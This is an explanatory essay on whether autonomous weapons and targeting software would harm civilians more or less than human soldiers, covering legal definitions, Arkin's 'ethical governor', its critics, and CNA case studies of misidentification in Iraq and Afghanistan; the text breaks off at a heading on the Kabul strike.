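# Comparing the harms of human and machine decision-makers in lethal force

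## Decisions to use lethal force and the harm they cause

Using lethal force in war requires deciding who or what counts as a target, how sure the attacker has to be, how much harm to bystanders is acceptable, and when to fire. For most of history people made all of these decisions, but computers now do part of the work through decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally approves each attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

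Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about what this change means for civilians. Some argue that machines could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do because machines don't feel fear or anger or seek revenge. Others argue that these weapons remove the reluctance, delay and political consequences that limit killing, so more people might die overall even if each attack kills fewer civilians. There is evidence relevant to both claims, but the answer also depends on what the machine is compared with.

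### One air strike from start to finish

Suppose an air force suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. Armed forces follow different procedures for deciding whether to attack, but the steps come in roughly the same order everywhere, even in a fast battle, when several of them happen within a few minutes.

The decision to attack a warehouse begins with intelligence. Drone footage shows trucks arriving at night, an intercepted call mentions a delivery, and an analyst connects the two. The analyst then nominates the warehouse, which means adding it to a list of proposed targets and giving a reason. A decision-support system can do much of this work because it can search more footage and phone records than a team of analysts could review. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (2026), Gault reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads a legal team at the International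 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said armed forces now create targets faster and attack them sooner, and questioned how much human control remains.

Next, somebody has to verify that this is the building the caller meant, that it holds rockets, and that it still holds them today. The last check is easy to neglect. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then carries only civilians again. (The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which states restrict particular kinds of arms.) An attacker who relies on yesterday's picture of the bus, taken when it carried troops, kills civilians. A person can do the checking, or software can compare new images with old ones, but both need current information.

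Planners then estimate the civilian harm. They choose a bomb, model how far its blast and fragments will reach, and estimate how many people are likely to be within that distance at the planned hour. Engineers understand the blast fairly well. The estimate of how many people are there is less certain because it depends on assumptions about who lives nearby and who is at home, and it will not include a family that moved in next door last week.

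After seeing the estimate, a commander, often with a lawyer present, approves, changes or rejects the strike. Where the staff use a decision-support system, a person still formally makes this decision. The aircrew or drone operator who releases the weapon has the last chance to hold back, for example if a school bus pulls up near the target.

With an autonomous weapon, approval comes before identification. The commander approves a kind of target (rocket launchers, for instance), an area and a period of time, and the weapon finds the particular launcher after take-off. No person verifies the individual target, because no one knows at the time of approval which one it will be. The estimate of civilian harm has to cover every spot in the area where the weapon might find something that matches. This difference between the two technologies is arguably bigger than any difference in their software,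 which can be nearly identical.

The last step is to assess what the strike did. The air force checks aerial images to see whether it destroyed the warehouse. These images don't show bodies under a collapsed roof, so much of the information about civilian deaths comes from people on the ground, such as relatives, hospital staff, journalists and outside investigators. Sometimes nobody can reconstruct what happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that when jamming cuts the link to an autonomous drone, its operators cannot check what it detected or aimed at, even after the strike. A patrol that shoots someone on an empty road may also leave little record, so a comparison of human and machine error must rely on incomplete data about both.

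### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above is close to a standard one. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia-style entry on the subject, uses almost the same wording and describes such weapons as "out of the loop". A weapon that needs a person for every shot is "in the loop", and one that runs partly by itself under a person who can always step in is "on the loop". These labels can be hard to apply. A commander can switch off an automatic sentry gun, which sounds like supervision, but the entry counts the gun as autonomous because it picks its own targets while it is on.

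Governments have worked on a more detailed version. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the GGE on LAWS, met under the CCW to draft elements of possible rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, defines such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still qualifies if a person sets the target's parameters in advance. The experts changed the wording before they adopted their report in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, their Chair explained to delegates that the test is what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind.

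A landmine is hard to classify under either version. No person intervenes after it is laid, but it is doubtful that it "selects" anything, because it responds to weight or a tripwire, and a child and a soldier can produce the same signal. Since the experts' draft also requires that the system identify its target, a simple mine probably falls outside it. Mines still closely resemble autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition of an antipersonnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The mine is best treated as the limiting case, a weapon that attacks with no judgement at all. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) explains that nobody can deploy a mine against a specific person.

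Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to Landmine Monitor, the yearly count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). The total was 10% higher than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), which clears mines. The previous edition of Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 6,279 casualties in 2024, 90% of them civilians. Those percentages give roughly 5,650 civilian casualties in 2024 and 5,820 in 2025, so the number of civilian casualties rose even though the civilian share fell.

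The 84% includes casualties from unexploded ordnance, some of it left over from bombs and shells that people aimed, and many people hurt or killed by mines long after the soldiers had gone home, so it should not be read as the error rate of a weapon without judgement. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, as civilians returned after the fall of the Assad government. A mine cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and has no time limit, and the statistics combine the effects of both. By contrast, designers can limit how long an autonomous weapon stays active. The experts' draft lists limits on duration, area and number of engagements (uses of force against a target), along with self-destruction or self-deactivation mechanisms. A drone that flies for an hour and carries one warhead can do far less damage than a minefield, even if its software is hardly better than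 a tripwire at recognising a soldier.

The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, is easier to classify. In its automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires by itself. A sailor could in principle intervene, but would have only seconds to do so. That makes Phalanx an autonomous weapon, and navies have had it at sea since the 1980s. On the Chair's reading, its defensive purpose does not change that. It poses little danger to civilians, mostly because it shoots at missiles. The ICRC argues that missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which are military objects by nature, are much less likely to turn out to be civilian than something like the bus. It has asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to such targets and to ban those that target people. One can therefore tell rather little about an autonomous weapon's risk to civilians without knowing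 its target and surroundings.

Whether a person or the machine selects a loitering munition's target depends on how the operator uses it. The munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until there is a target to strike. If an operator watches the video and picks out a tank, the operator has selected the target. If the operator sends it to destroy any tank in the valley, the munition selects the target. The Chair drew a similar line. He said that planners who have themselves identified a particular formation have determined the targets, but that a system that makes its own choice within a class of targets falls inside the definition. Many designs could offer both modes. Under a test of capability, such a munition appears to count as autonomous even when its operator steers it by hand, so researchers comparing the harm done by people and machines can't rely on the legal category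 alone and need to know which mode was in use when somebody died.

If an officer approves each attack on a targeting list, the software that produced the list falls outside the definition and counts as a decision-support system. This rule is weak because it treats an approval given after a few seconds the same as one given after a day's work. Gault cites Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to pick targets in Gaza, and writes that the Israeli military did not thoroughly vet its lists. If that is right, the software did most of the deciding, even though a person formally made the decision. How often this happens depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

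### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to all of these weapons. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians, such as using a smaller bomb or waiting until the street is empty.

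Because the rule on proportionality refers to "expected" harm, lawyers judge the attack on the warehouse by what the commander knew, or could reasonably have found out, before the bomb fell. A commander can obey the law and kill a dozen civilians, or break it and kill none because the fuze failed. Using a machine could therefore reduce casualties without reducing violations of the law, or the reverse. The law also does not treat the machine as a wrongdoer. In the experts' draft, legal obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". If an autonomous weapon hits the bus, lawyers examine the conduct of the people who built, approved and launched it, and what those people could have foreseen.

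### Four ways to kill the wrong people

Misidentification is an attack on civilians in the mistaken belief that they are a military target, such as a strike on a warehouse that was thought to hold rockets but held flour or sheltering families. Collateral damage is harm to civilians from an attack on a correctly identified target, as when the warehouse does hold rockets but the blast kills people next door. In a deliberate killing, the attacker knows that the victims are civilians and attacks them anyway, out of revenge or on orders. Fratricide is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, such as a friendly patrol that has taken cover in the warehouse. Its victims are usually soldiers, so counts of civilian deaths usually exclude them.

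These harms have different causes, so a machine might reduce one without reducing another. Better target recognition should reduce misidentification, and perhaps fratricide too if the weapon can also recognise its own side. It would not protect the family living next to the rockets, because the commander looked at an estimate and accepted the risk to them. A smaller or more accurate bomb would help them, but hitting a chosen point accurately does not require autonomy, since a person can aim a guided bomb. People who argue about autonomous weapons often confuse this kind of accuracy with autonomy.

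Autonomous weapons do not feel anger, so they will not deliberately kill villagers in revenge for a comrade's death. But they can be programmed to kill villagers, which a soldier might refuse to do. The ICRC warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse such weapons.

In practice the categories are hard to distinguish. Investigators can often establish that the dead were civilians, but to tell misidentification from collateral damage they also have to know what the attacker was aiming at and why, and armed forces seldom publish that. Sometimes planners bomb a building despite knowing very little about it, which is worse than an honest mistake but hard to prove as intent. A single total of civilian deaths, whether people or machines caused them, can hide a fall in one kind of harm and a rise in another.

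### Where things stand

Autonomous weapons have already killed people, including soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and, in July 2026, three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz recounts. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. The governmental experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discussed the question in Geneva in November. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). However, the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a text. Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on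 AI weapons* (2026) that the text was weakened on the final night, when "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. On 21 November states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and they left its legal force open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

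## The argument that machines would harm fewer civilians

The best-known case that machines could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped to fund. He set it out in 2010 in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He did not expect robots to behave perfectly in battle, only better than soldiers, whose record Arkin (2015) later called an "unfortunate low bar". He spread the reasoning over several papers, but it comes down to five premises:

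1. Soldiers wrongly kill civilians at a significant rate.
2. Fear, anger, revenge, self-preservation and overload cause much of this killing.
3. Engineers can build machines that are free of these causes.
4. Engineers can make machines obey the law of war.
5. People ought to prefer whatever harms fewer civilians.

If all of this is true, armed forces should use autonomous weapons wherever those weapons would do less harm than soldiers. The claims about how often soldiers kill civilians, and why, are empirical, so the record of past wars can support or undermine them. The claims about what engineers can do are predictions. The claim about what people ought to prefer is moral, so data cannot settle it.

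Arkin draws his evidence about soldiers from histories of atrocity and a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. His explanations for war crimes include revenge for dead comrades, frustration, immaturity and pleasure in killing. A machine has no comrades to avenge, but Arkin also lists unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to identify, and pressure to produce a high body count. Using machines removes none of these, and an officer can give a robot a bad order too. Arkin also lists reasons why armed groups kill civilians on purpose, including genocide, punishment and military usefulness. He points out that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but people can still program a machine to carry out such killings.

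Arkin's first reason for optimism about machines is that they don't have to protect themselves. A soldier who waits to see whether a man is holding a rifle or a pipe may be shot while waiting, whereas a robot that waits risks only hardware. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood suggests that a robot could even move closer to look if the suspect might be a child with a toy gun. This is probably the most persuasive part of the argument, because it doesn't require especially capable software. But it isn't really an argument for autonomy, because the pilot of a remote-controlled drone is also safe from the people on the screen. Arkin himself notes that abuses happen with remotely flown drones too, and fear for one's own life can't explain those.

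He also expects other advantages. Robots could carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. They could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the human habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also record and report crimes, which might discourage people from committing them.

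These advantages reduce the total harm only if the machine's new mistakes do not outweigh them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers in some set of engagements wrongly kill ten civilians, six out of fear or anger and four through honest error. A machine without emotions avoids the first six deaths, but if it is worse than the soldiers at recognising people and kills twelve by mistake, it does more harm than they did. The argument therefore holds only for machines that are calm and also see and judge about as well as people do.

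### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's laboratory built software called the ethical governor to try to show that engineers could make a machine obey the law. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. When a robot's main controller selects an action, such as firing a missile, the ethical governor can block the command before it reaches the weapon.

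It works from a list of constraints, each of which is a rule in plain language plus a logical formula. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, applies when the software has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the law of war stay in permanent memory. Rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when to fire, change with each mission. Once a person has authorised the use of lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, the governor goes through these steps:

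1. **Certainty.** The recognition software gives each possible target a label, such as "combatant", and a certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot does not fire, though it can move to get a better view.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks every prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
3. **Obligations.** The absence of a prohibition is not enough. At least one rule from the mission's orders, such as an order to destroy enemy convoys, must require the attack.
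4. **Estimate of harm.** The software takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release positions, looking for the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is still too high for a target of this importance, it tries a less powerful weapon.
5. **Permission or veto.** If it finds an acceptable combination, the robot attacks. Otherwise the robot carries on with its mission, and the governor reports which rule stopped the attack.

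In symbols, the robot fires only if

$$\lambda \ge \tau \;\wedge\; \neg F \;\wedge\; O \;\wedge\; h_{\min} \le H(n)$$

where $\lambda$ is the certainty and $\tau$ the threshold, $F$ means that some prohibition applies, $O$ means that some obligation applies, $h_{\min}$ is the lowest expected harm the search has found, and $H(n)$ is the most harm the rules tolerate for a target of importance $n$. The prototype used five levels of importance. At level 1 it tolerated no collateral damage, at level 2 a low amount, at levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and at level 5 a high amount. Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstration.

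The team then tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one test the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The controller proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. This matched the US military's correct decision in 2006 not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) used the same scene and explained that it re-enacts that event.

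In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The software rejected release positions where the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It then dropped the bomb from a position that spared both, although this could kill the people in the taxi. The team's procedure stops searching once it finds a tolerable way to use the most effective weapon, so it never checks whether a missile would have spared the taxi. A lawyer might object that the rule of precautions can require a smaller weapon. A commander could reply that, under the figures the team invented for the test, the missile had only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb.

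The simulation gave the governor all the information it needed, so the drone did not have to identify the vehicles as an enemy convoy or the building as a hospital. Arkin's team stated openly that they were assuming accurate target recognition and a reliable measure of its uncertainty. This is a very large assumption. In the earlier example of the warehouse on the edge of town, the recognition software might report with 95% certainty that the warehouse holds rockets, when in fact the rockets were removed yesterday and families are now sheltering inside. Because the governor applies its rules to that report, it will approve the attack without breaking any of them.

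People also have to supply the certainty threshold and the importance of the target. An officer who changes a target's importance from 2 to 5 raises the tolerable harm from low to high without changing any legal rule in the software. The prototype shows that software can apply written rules consistently once it has the facts. This is useful because a frightened or angry soldier may not, but applying rules consistently is only a small part of obeying the law of war.

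Some of the law is also hard to write as rules. In a 2017 chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Arkin acknowledged that ethical rules tend to be abstract and imprecise and often conflict. "Do not cause excessive harm" is much harder to translate into code than "Do not bomb near a hospital". The governor's table of importance and harm replaces the judgement of what is excessive with numbers that somebody has to choose.

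The governor's veto is not necessarily final. In the design that Arkin and colleagues describe, operators can override the governor in both directions. One person can stop an attack that the governor has allowed, but firing against its refusal takes two people with separate codes, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The designers recommend against overriding a refusal and suggest that it may be wise to leave the option out altogether, though an army that buys the weapon might want to keep it.

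### Arkin's limits and Müller's "good news"

Arkin wanted to restrict such machines to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, where designers could anticipate most of the situations that might come up. He called this "bounded morality". The machines would fight in intense wars between states, not against insurgents, so that they would meet fewer civilians. They would work alongside soldiers, and people could override them. Arkin supported a moratorium on developing and deploying the machines until research had shown that they could do better than soldiers, but he did not support a permanent ban.

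These limits make Arkin's predictions easier to believe, but they also exclude the kind of war that produced much of the evidence about soldiers. That evidence comes largely from Iraq and Vietnam, where troops fought insurgents who lived among civilians. A robot that hunts tanks in a war between two states would not be there to prevent a massacre in a village. Room clearing is also a strange choice for a mission with few surprises, since the people in a room may be a family. And any soldiers who stay on the battlefield would still feel fear and anger, although the robots might report what the soldiers do.

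The philosopher Vincent Müller makes a broader case based on consequences in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016). He argues that autonomous weapons can already follow the law when attacking targets such as tanks, ships and aircraft, but that telling individual combatants from civilians will stay difficult for some time. He expects fewer deaths among both soldiers and civilians. Robots don't rape or get angry, he writes, and they don't intentionally commit war crimes "unless programmed to do so". He also thinks their digital records would make it easier for courts to establish who was responsible for a crime.

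Müller admits that these weapons might also make wars more likely, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces milder political consequences for fighting. He therefore concludes that the weapons are good news provided that they do not substantially raise the probability of war. For example, weapons that made each war a fifth less harmful would reduce total harm only if the number of wars rose by less than a quarter.

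Müller thinks any rise in the risk of war would be temporary, because the risk falls again once the other side has the same weapons. That may hold between large states, but an insurgent group fighting a rich country may never catch up. He also says the consequences would certainly be bad if the weapons became cheap and easy to obtain. He proposes binding technical standards to deal with some of these problems, and would make it a war crime to manufacture or distribute weapons that don't meet them. Ten years later, states have not agreed on any such standards.

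### Tonkens's and Sparrow's objections

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens sympathised with Arkin's aims and agreed that if armies are going to use such machines, engineers ought to program them to behave ethically. But he thought it unclear whether the machines could behave better than people. He also pointed out that people would still take part in the war and would go on committing crimes, especially when they faced the complicated new ethical problems of automated warfare.

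Tonkens's most important objection is that adding well-behaved machines to a war does not necessarily make it a better war. A robot might do very well in its own engagements while the soldiers around it behave as before, or while commanders order more attacks because they trust the robot. Lethal robots also may not be the best way to prevent soldiers' crimes. An army could train and supervise its soldiers better, or give them software that warns them before they break the law. Arkin says he would welcome such software. If it worked, an autonomous weapon would have to outperform soldiers who had that help, which would be harder than outperforming the troops in the Iraq survey.

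Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, is more doubtful that the machines could follow the law. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he points out that a weapon that hunts armed men must distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even when it recognises a rifle, it needs context, because in some places civilian men carry guns as a matter of honour. It must also distinguish a wounded soldier who can no longer fight from one lying in ambush, though the two may look much alike. To judge whether civilian harm is excessive, it has to understand what an attack would achieve in the wider war. Sparrow thought such judgements would require close to human-level intelligence. Software has improved enormously since he wrote, so his examples are now more useful as tests for machines than as proof of what they cannot do.

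Sparrow also criticises the governor for treating ethics as clear rules with a clear order of priority. He argues that knowing why murder is wrong requires an understanding of intention, rights and justice, which software that matches situations to rules does not have. Arkin had already responded to this kind of criticism in an earlier essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*: "The full moral faculties of humans need not be reproduced". For many rules this seems right. A machine that reliably avoids hospitals protects the patients even if it does not understand why hospitals matter. The response is less convincing for proportionality, because no one has written down a rule that gives the right result in every case.

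Sparrow argues that having the weapon ask a person for help in difficult cases would not solve the problem, because the weapon would lose its speed and could not work where jamming cuts the radio link. He adds that a machine that can't be trusted to make ethical judgements can't be trusted to notice when its judgements are unreliable. This is slightly overstated, since software can flag an unfamiliar image without being able to interpret it. But it would not request help when it is wrong with high confidence, and those are the mistakes that kill people.

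Arkin has two better answers, and Sparrow takes both seriously. The first is to restrict the machines to places with few civilians and to targets that look military. Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might distinguish targets reliably in submarine warfare, in air combat, or against tanks and artillery in a confined area, perhaps more reliably than people. This concession is substantial and fits the ICRC's view that such weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature. But the restriction also limits how many civilians the weapons could save, because few are at risk in settings such as submarine warfare.

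Arkin's second answer is that a machine only has to do better than soldiers. Sparrow replies that this may be the wrong standard when innocent lives are at stake. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no excuse that other soldiers usually kill three. On this view, only someone who cares solely about the final number of deaths would deploy a machine that is likely to break the rules. This objection is to the moral premise, so it would still apply if every factual claim about machines were true.

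Sparrow is right about how to judge the soldier, but a government choosing whom or what to send is in a different position. It knows from experience that some of its soldiers will commit crimes, so if it refused to send anyone or anything that might, it could not send soldiers either. When a government will certainly attack and can only choose between soldiers and machines, Arkin has the stronger case, at least if casualties matter most. Critics also raise dignity and responsibility, which do not depend on the number of casualties.

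Wood accepts all the factual claims in favour of the machines but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a robot that can aim better than any person and does not have to protect itself rarely needs to kill anyone, so making it lethal would cause unnecessary harm. His objection would mostly protect enemy soldiers, but it shows that Arkin's premises support using an accurate, expendable machine without giving any particular reason to make it lethal.

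### From "could be built" to "will be built"

When Arkin writes about machines, he mostly describes what engineers could do. Robots "can be designed without emotions", they "need not" protect themselves, and they could save lives "if done correctly". His evidence about people concerns what soldiers have actually done, so the argument compares real soldiers with a machine at its best. Comparing a perfectly trained soldier with a cheap drone running poor software would be equally unfair.

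Arkin and colleagues say that a robot should value civilian lives above its own continued existence, but admit there is "no guarantee" that anyone would give it that ability. Arkin also warns that robots could make violations worse if armies use them without suitable precautions.

Armies have reasons not to build a robot that holds its fire until it is certain. Such a robot will fail to fire on some real targets, and the enemy will destroy some of these robots while they wait. Better sensors cost money. Lowering the certainty threshold makes the weapon fire more often, which a commander who is losing a battle may want. Arkin hopes to protect civilians "ideally without eroding mission performance", but when the two goals conflict, the software cannot make an army put civilians first.

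A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that in a certain number of engagements soldiers would wrongly kill 10 civilians, a carefully built machine 5 and a carelessly built one 20. If a share $q$ of the machines in use are careful ones, the expected number of deaths is

$$5q + 20(1-q)$$

This is less than 10 only if $q$ is greater than two thirds. The numbers are invented, but with other numbers we would still learn almost nothing about $q$ from a proof that a careful machine is possible, because $q$ depends on procurement, law, training and the state of the war.

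The weaker claim, that engineers could build a more humane weapon, supports further research and counts against a permanent ban that assumes machines can never do better. This is most of what Arkin asked for. The claim does not show that armies should deploy the weapons they actually have, or that civilians will be safer when they do. Showing either would require knowing how people will build and use these weapons.

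Arkin expected existing law to provide much of the restraint on autonomous weapons. He wrote that it forbids their use until they have been shown to distinguish targets adequately and respect proportionality. In the 2017 UNODA chapter, he estimated that ethical software of the kind he was developing was "likely a decade or two away" from possible use in battle, which means 2027 at the earliest. Armies did not wait for his moratorium or his software, and autonomous weapons have already killed soldiers and civilians in Ukraine. These weapons therefore have to be judged by their results in tests and in battle rather than by the software Arkin designed. The deaths in Ukraine do not prove that the weapons are worse than soldiers.

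Even with a good record of what the machines do, the claim that they harm fewer civilians depends on whom or what they are compared with. Arkin usually compares them with soldiers in combat, while Müller often compares them with remote-controlled drones, whose pilots are already out of danger. Tonkens's objection suggests comparing them with soldiers who have better safeguards. Wood thinks that comparing machines with soldiers is confusing, because the machines are weapons and weapons are subject to different legal rules. A government might also use machines for attacks it would never order if it had to send its own troops. In those cases the alternative is no attack, so the machines' harm to civilians should be compared with zero.

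## Human error in identifying targets

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mostly from atrocities and the attitudes of troops in Iraq. But soldiers also kill civilians without anger or any wish for revenge, because they mistake them for fighters, and a machine without emotions could make the same mistake.

### What CNA learned from 2,000 incidents

Much of the evidence about these mistakes comes from CNA, a research organisation that works largely for the US military. Larry Lewis and his colleagues at CNA first studied friendly fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they reconstructed incidents from investigation reports, digital records from combat systems, and press coverage. In one case, a pilot had correct information about a threat but connected it with the wrong place, and attacked civilians and friendly troops.

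The team then applied the same method to civilian casualties. In Iraq, most of these came from shootings at checkpoints and around convoys, and US forces caused more than 500 in the first half of 2005. In Afghanistan, the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) began tracking incidents in late 2008. Its staff kept a spreadsheet of the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed, which CNA's analysts periodically corrected. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) puts the whole collection at about 2,000 incidents, including later ones from Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

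CNA sorted the incidents into 12 pathways to harm, which fall under misidentification or collateral damage. Misidentification can begin with misperception, when soldiers mistake one thing for another, such as a farm tool for a rifle. It can also begin with misassociation, when they apply accurate intelligence to the wrong person. For example, a drone crew might follow a fighter's car into traffic and end up tracking a family's car instead.

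In collateral damage cases, commanders sometimes foresaw the harm and accepted it, but more often they didn't foresee it. They failed to notice a family inside a building, somebody walked into the area just before impact, the bomb went astray, or stored explosives blew up.

CNA (2018) concluded that misidentification led to about half of all the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. US commanders there had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. Lewis and Ilachinski later wrote "about half the time", which refers to incidents rather than people. The two proportions can differ because a mistaken air strike on a convoy hurts more people than a mistaken shot at one farmer.

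One half is also a share of the harm, not an error rate. Suppose that 20 attacks hurt civilians and that 10 of those were misidentifications. The share is one half whether the soldiers made 1,000 attacks in all or only 100, but they misidentified people in 1% of attacks in the first case and 10% in the second. A fair comparison with a machine would also need the number of times soldiers looked at a man with a shovel and correctly left him alone, but a decision not to fire usually leaves little record.

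The figure puts a rough limit on what better target recognition could achieve. If nothing else had changed, a machine that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would have prevented about half of these casualties. It might have prevented more if it had also noticed bystanders whom the attackers missed, although even a better drone camera can't see people through a roof.

The records also have gaps. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) found that military investigations varied widely in detail, and that even the people involved in an incident often never saw the results. It also cites a military review that found outside sources had reported 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Mistakes that no outsider reported are therefore probably under-represented in CNA's collection.

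### Friendly fire in Iraq

Soldiers sometimes kill members of their own side, despite having strong reasons not to and despite their familiar uniforms and radios. In the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, fratricide caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%, by CNA's count. Friendly fire makes up a larger share of casualties when the enemy inflicts few.

One incident may account for more than half of the 19. At Nasiriyah on 23 March, a company of Marines in a firefight called for air support without knowing where another company was. The pilots heard from the ground that no friendly forces were north of a certain bridge, but the other company had crossed it. They attacked at least eight times and, according to CNA, killed at least 10 Marines.

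Five days later, near Basra, two American pilots saw orange objects on a convoy and wondered whether they were panels marking friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who replied that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots decided the objects were rockets, the kind of target they expected to find. They attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

The US military reduced fratricide sooner than civilian casualties, partly because friendly units can carry equipment that identifies them and share their positions. Civilians have no equivalent, so a machine that is very good at recognising its own side may still be bad at recognising civilians.

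### Kunar and Uruzgan

On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, Afghanistan, watched four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for the previous week, and the soldiers expected another attack that day. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. One seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The soldiers' commander approved an attack in self-defence.

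The attack killed one girl and wounded four, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers had seen four people, but the attack hit five.

In another of CNA's cases, from February 2010, a US sniper shot a man who climbed out of a ditch with something in his hand after a firefight. Afghan police officers with the snipers realised too late that he was a local farmer.

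Nine days after that shooting, a series of mistakes in Uruzgan province killed far more people. A US Special Forces team had flown in with Afghan soldiers and police to search the village of Khod. While they waited for daylight, they received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. A Predator drone's crew saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they were the enemy. Lewis told Schifrin and Rogin of the PBS NewsHour in 2021 that the Americans knew the direction in which enemy fighters lay, and picked the nearest vehicles in that direction. If so, they applied correct information about enemy fighters to the wrong people.

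The passengers were civilians from poor villages. In *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the geographer Derek Gregory lists men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, and families going to medical appointments or visiting relatives. The drone crew followed them for about three and a half hours. During this time a pickup truck joined the two SUVs, and the convoy changed direction several times, stopped for prayers, and drove away from the US team until they were about 12 kilometres apart.

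Imagery analysts at another location were watching the same video and told the drone crew that there were children with the vehicles. The analysts had no direct link to the team in Afghanistan, so their observations had to go through the crew, who were at an air base in Nevada. The crew's descriptions often differed from the analysts' and generally made the convoy sound more aggressive. The team never learned that the analysts had reported children.

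Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, wrote that the drone crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. He also found that badly run command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis he needed, the Southeast Missourian reported.

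The ground commander therefore believed that armed men were coming for his team. Stars and Stripes reported that the Special Forces took the convoy for a Taliban force trying to outflank them. Soldiers who believed this could see even a convoy driving away as a threat. The commander called in helicopters, whose crews also believed that the vehicles posed an immediate danger. The crews hit the convoy with missiles and then fired rockets at individual people.

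The pilots then saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan usually means women. They stopped firing and radioed that there might be civilian casualties. The official toll was up to 23 dead and 12 injured, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

The helicopter crews looked at the people themselves instead of relying on someone else's description. They also acted on a detail that contradicted what they believed, which the drone crew had not done in three and a half hours. This is evidence that people can correct a mistake during an attack, but may do so only after firing missiles.

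### The Kabul strike

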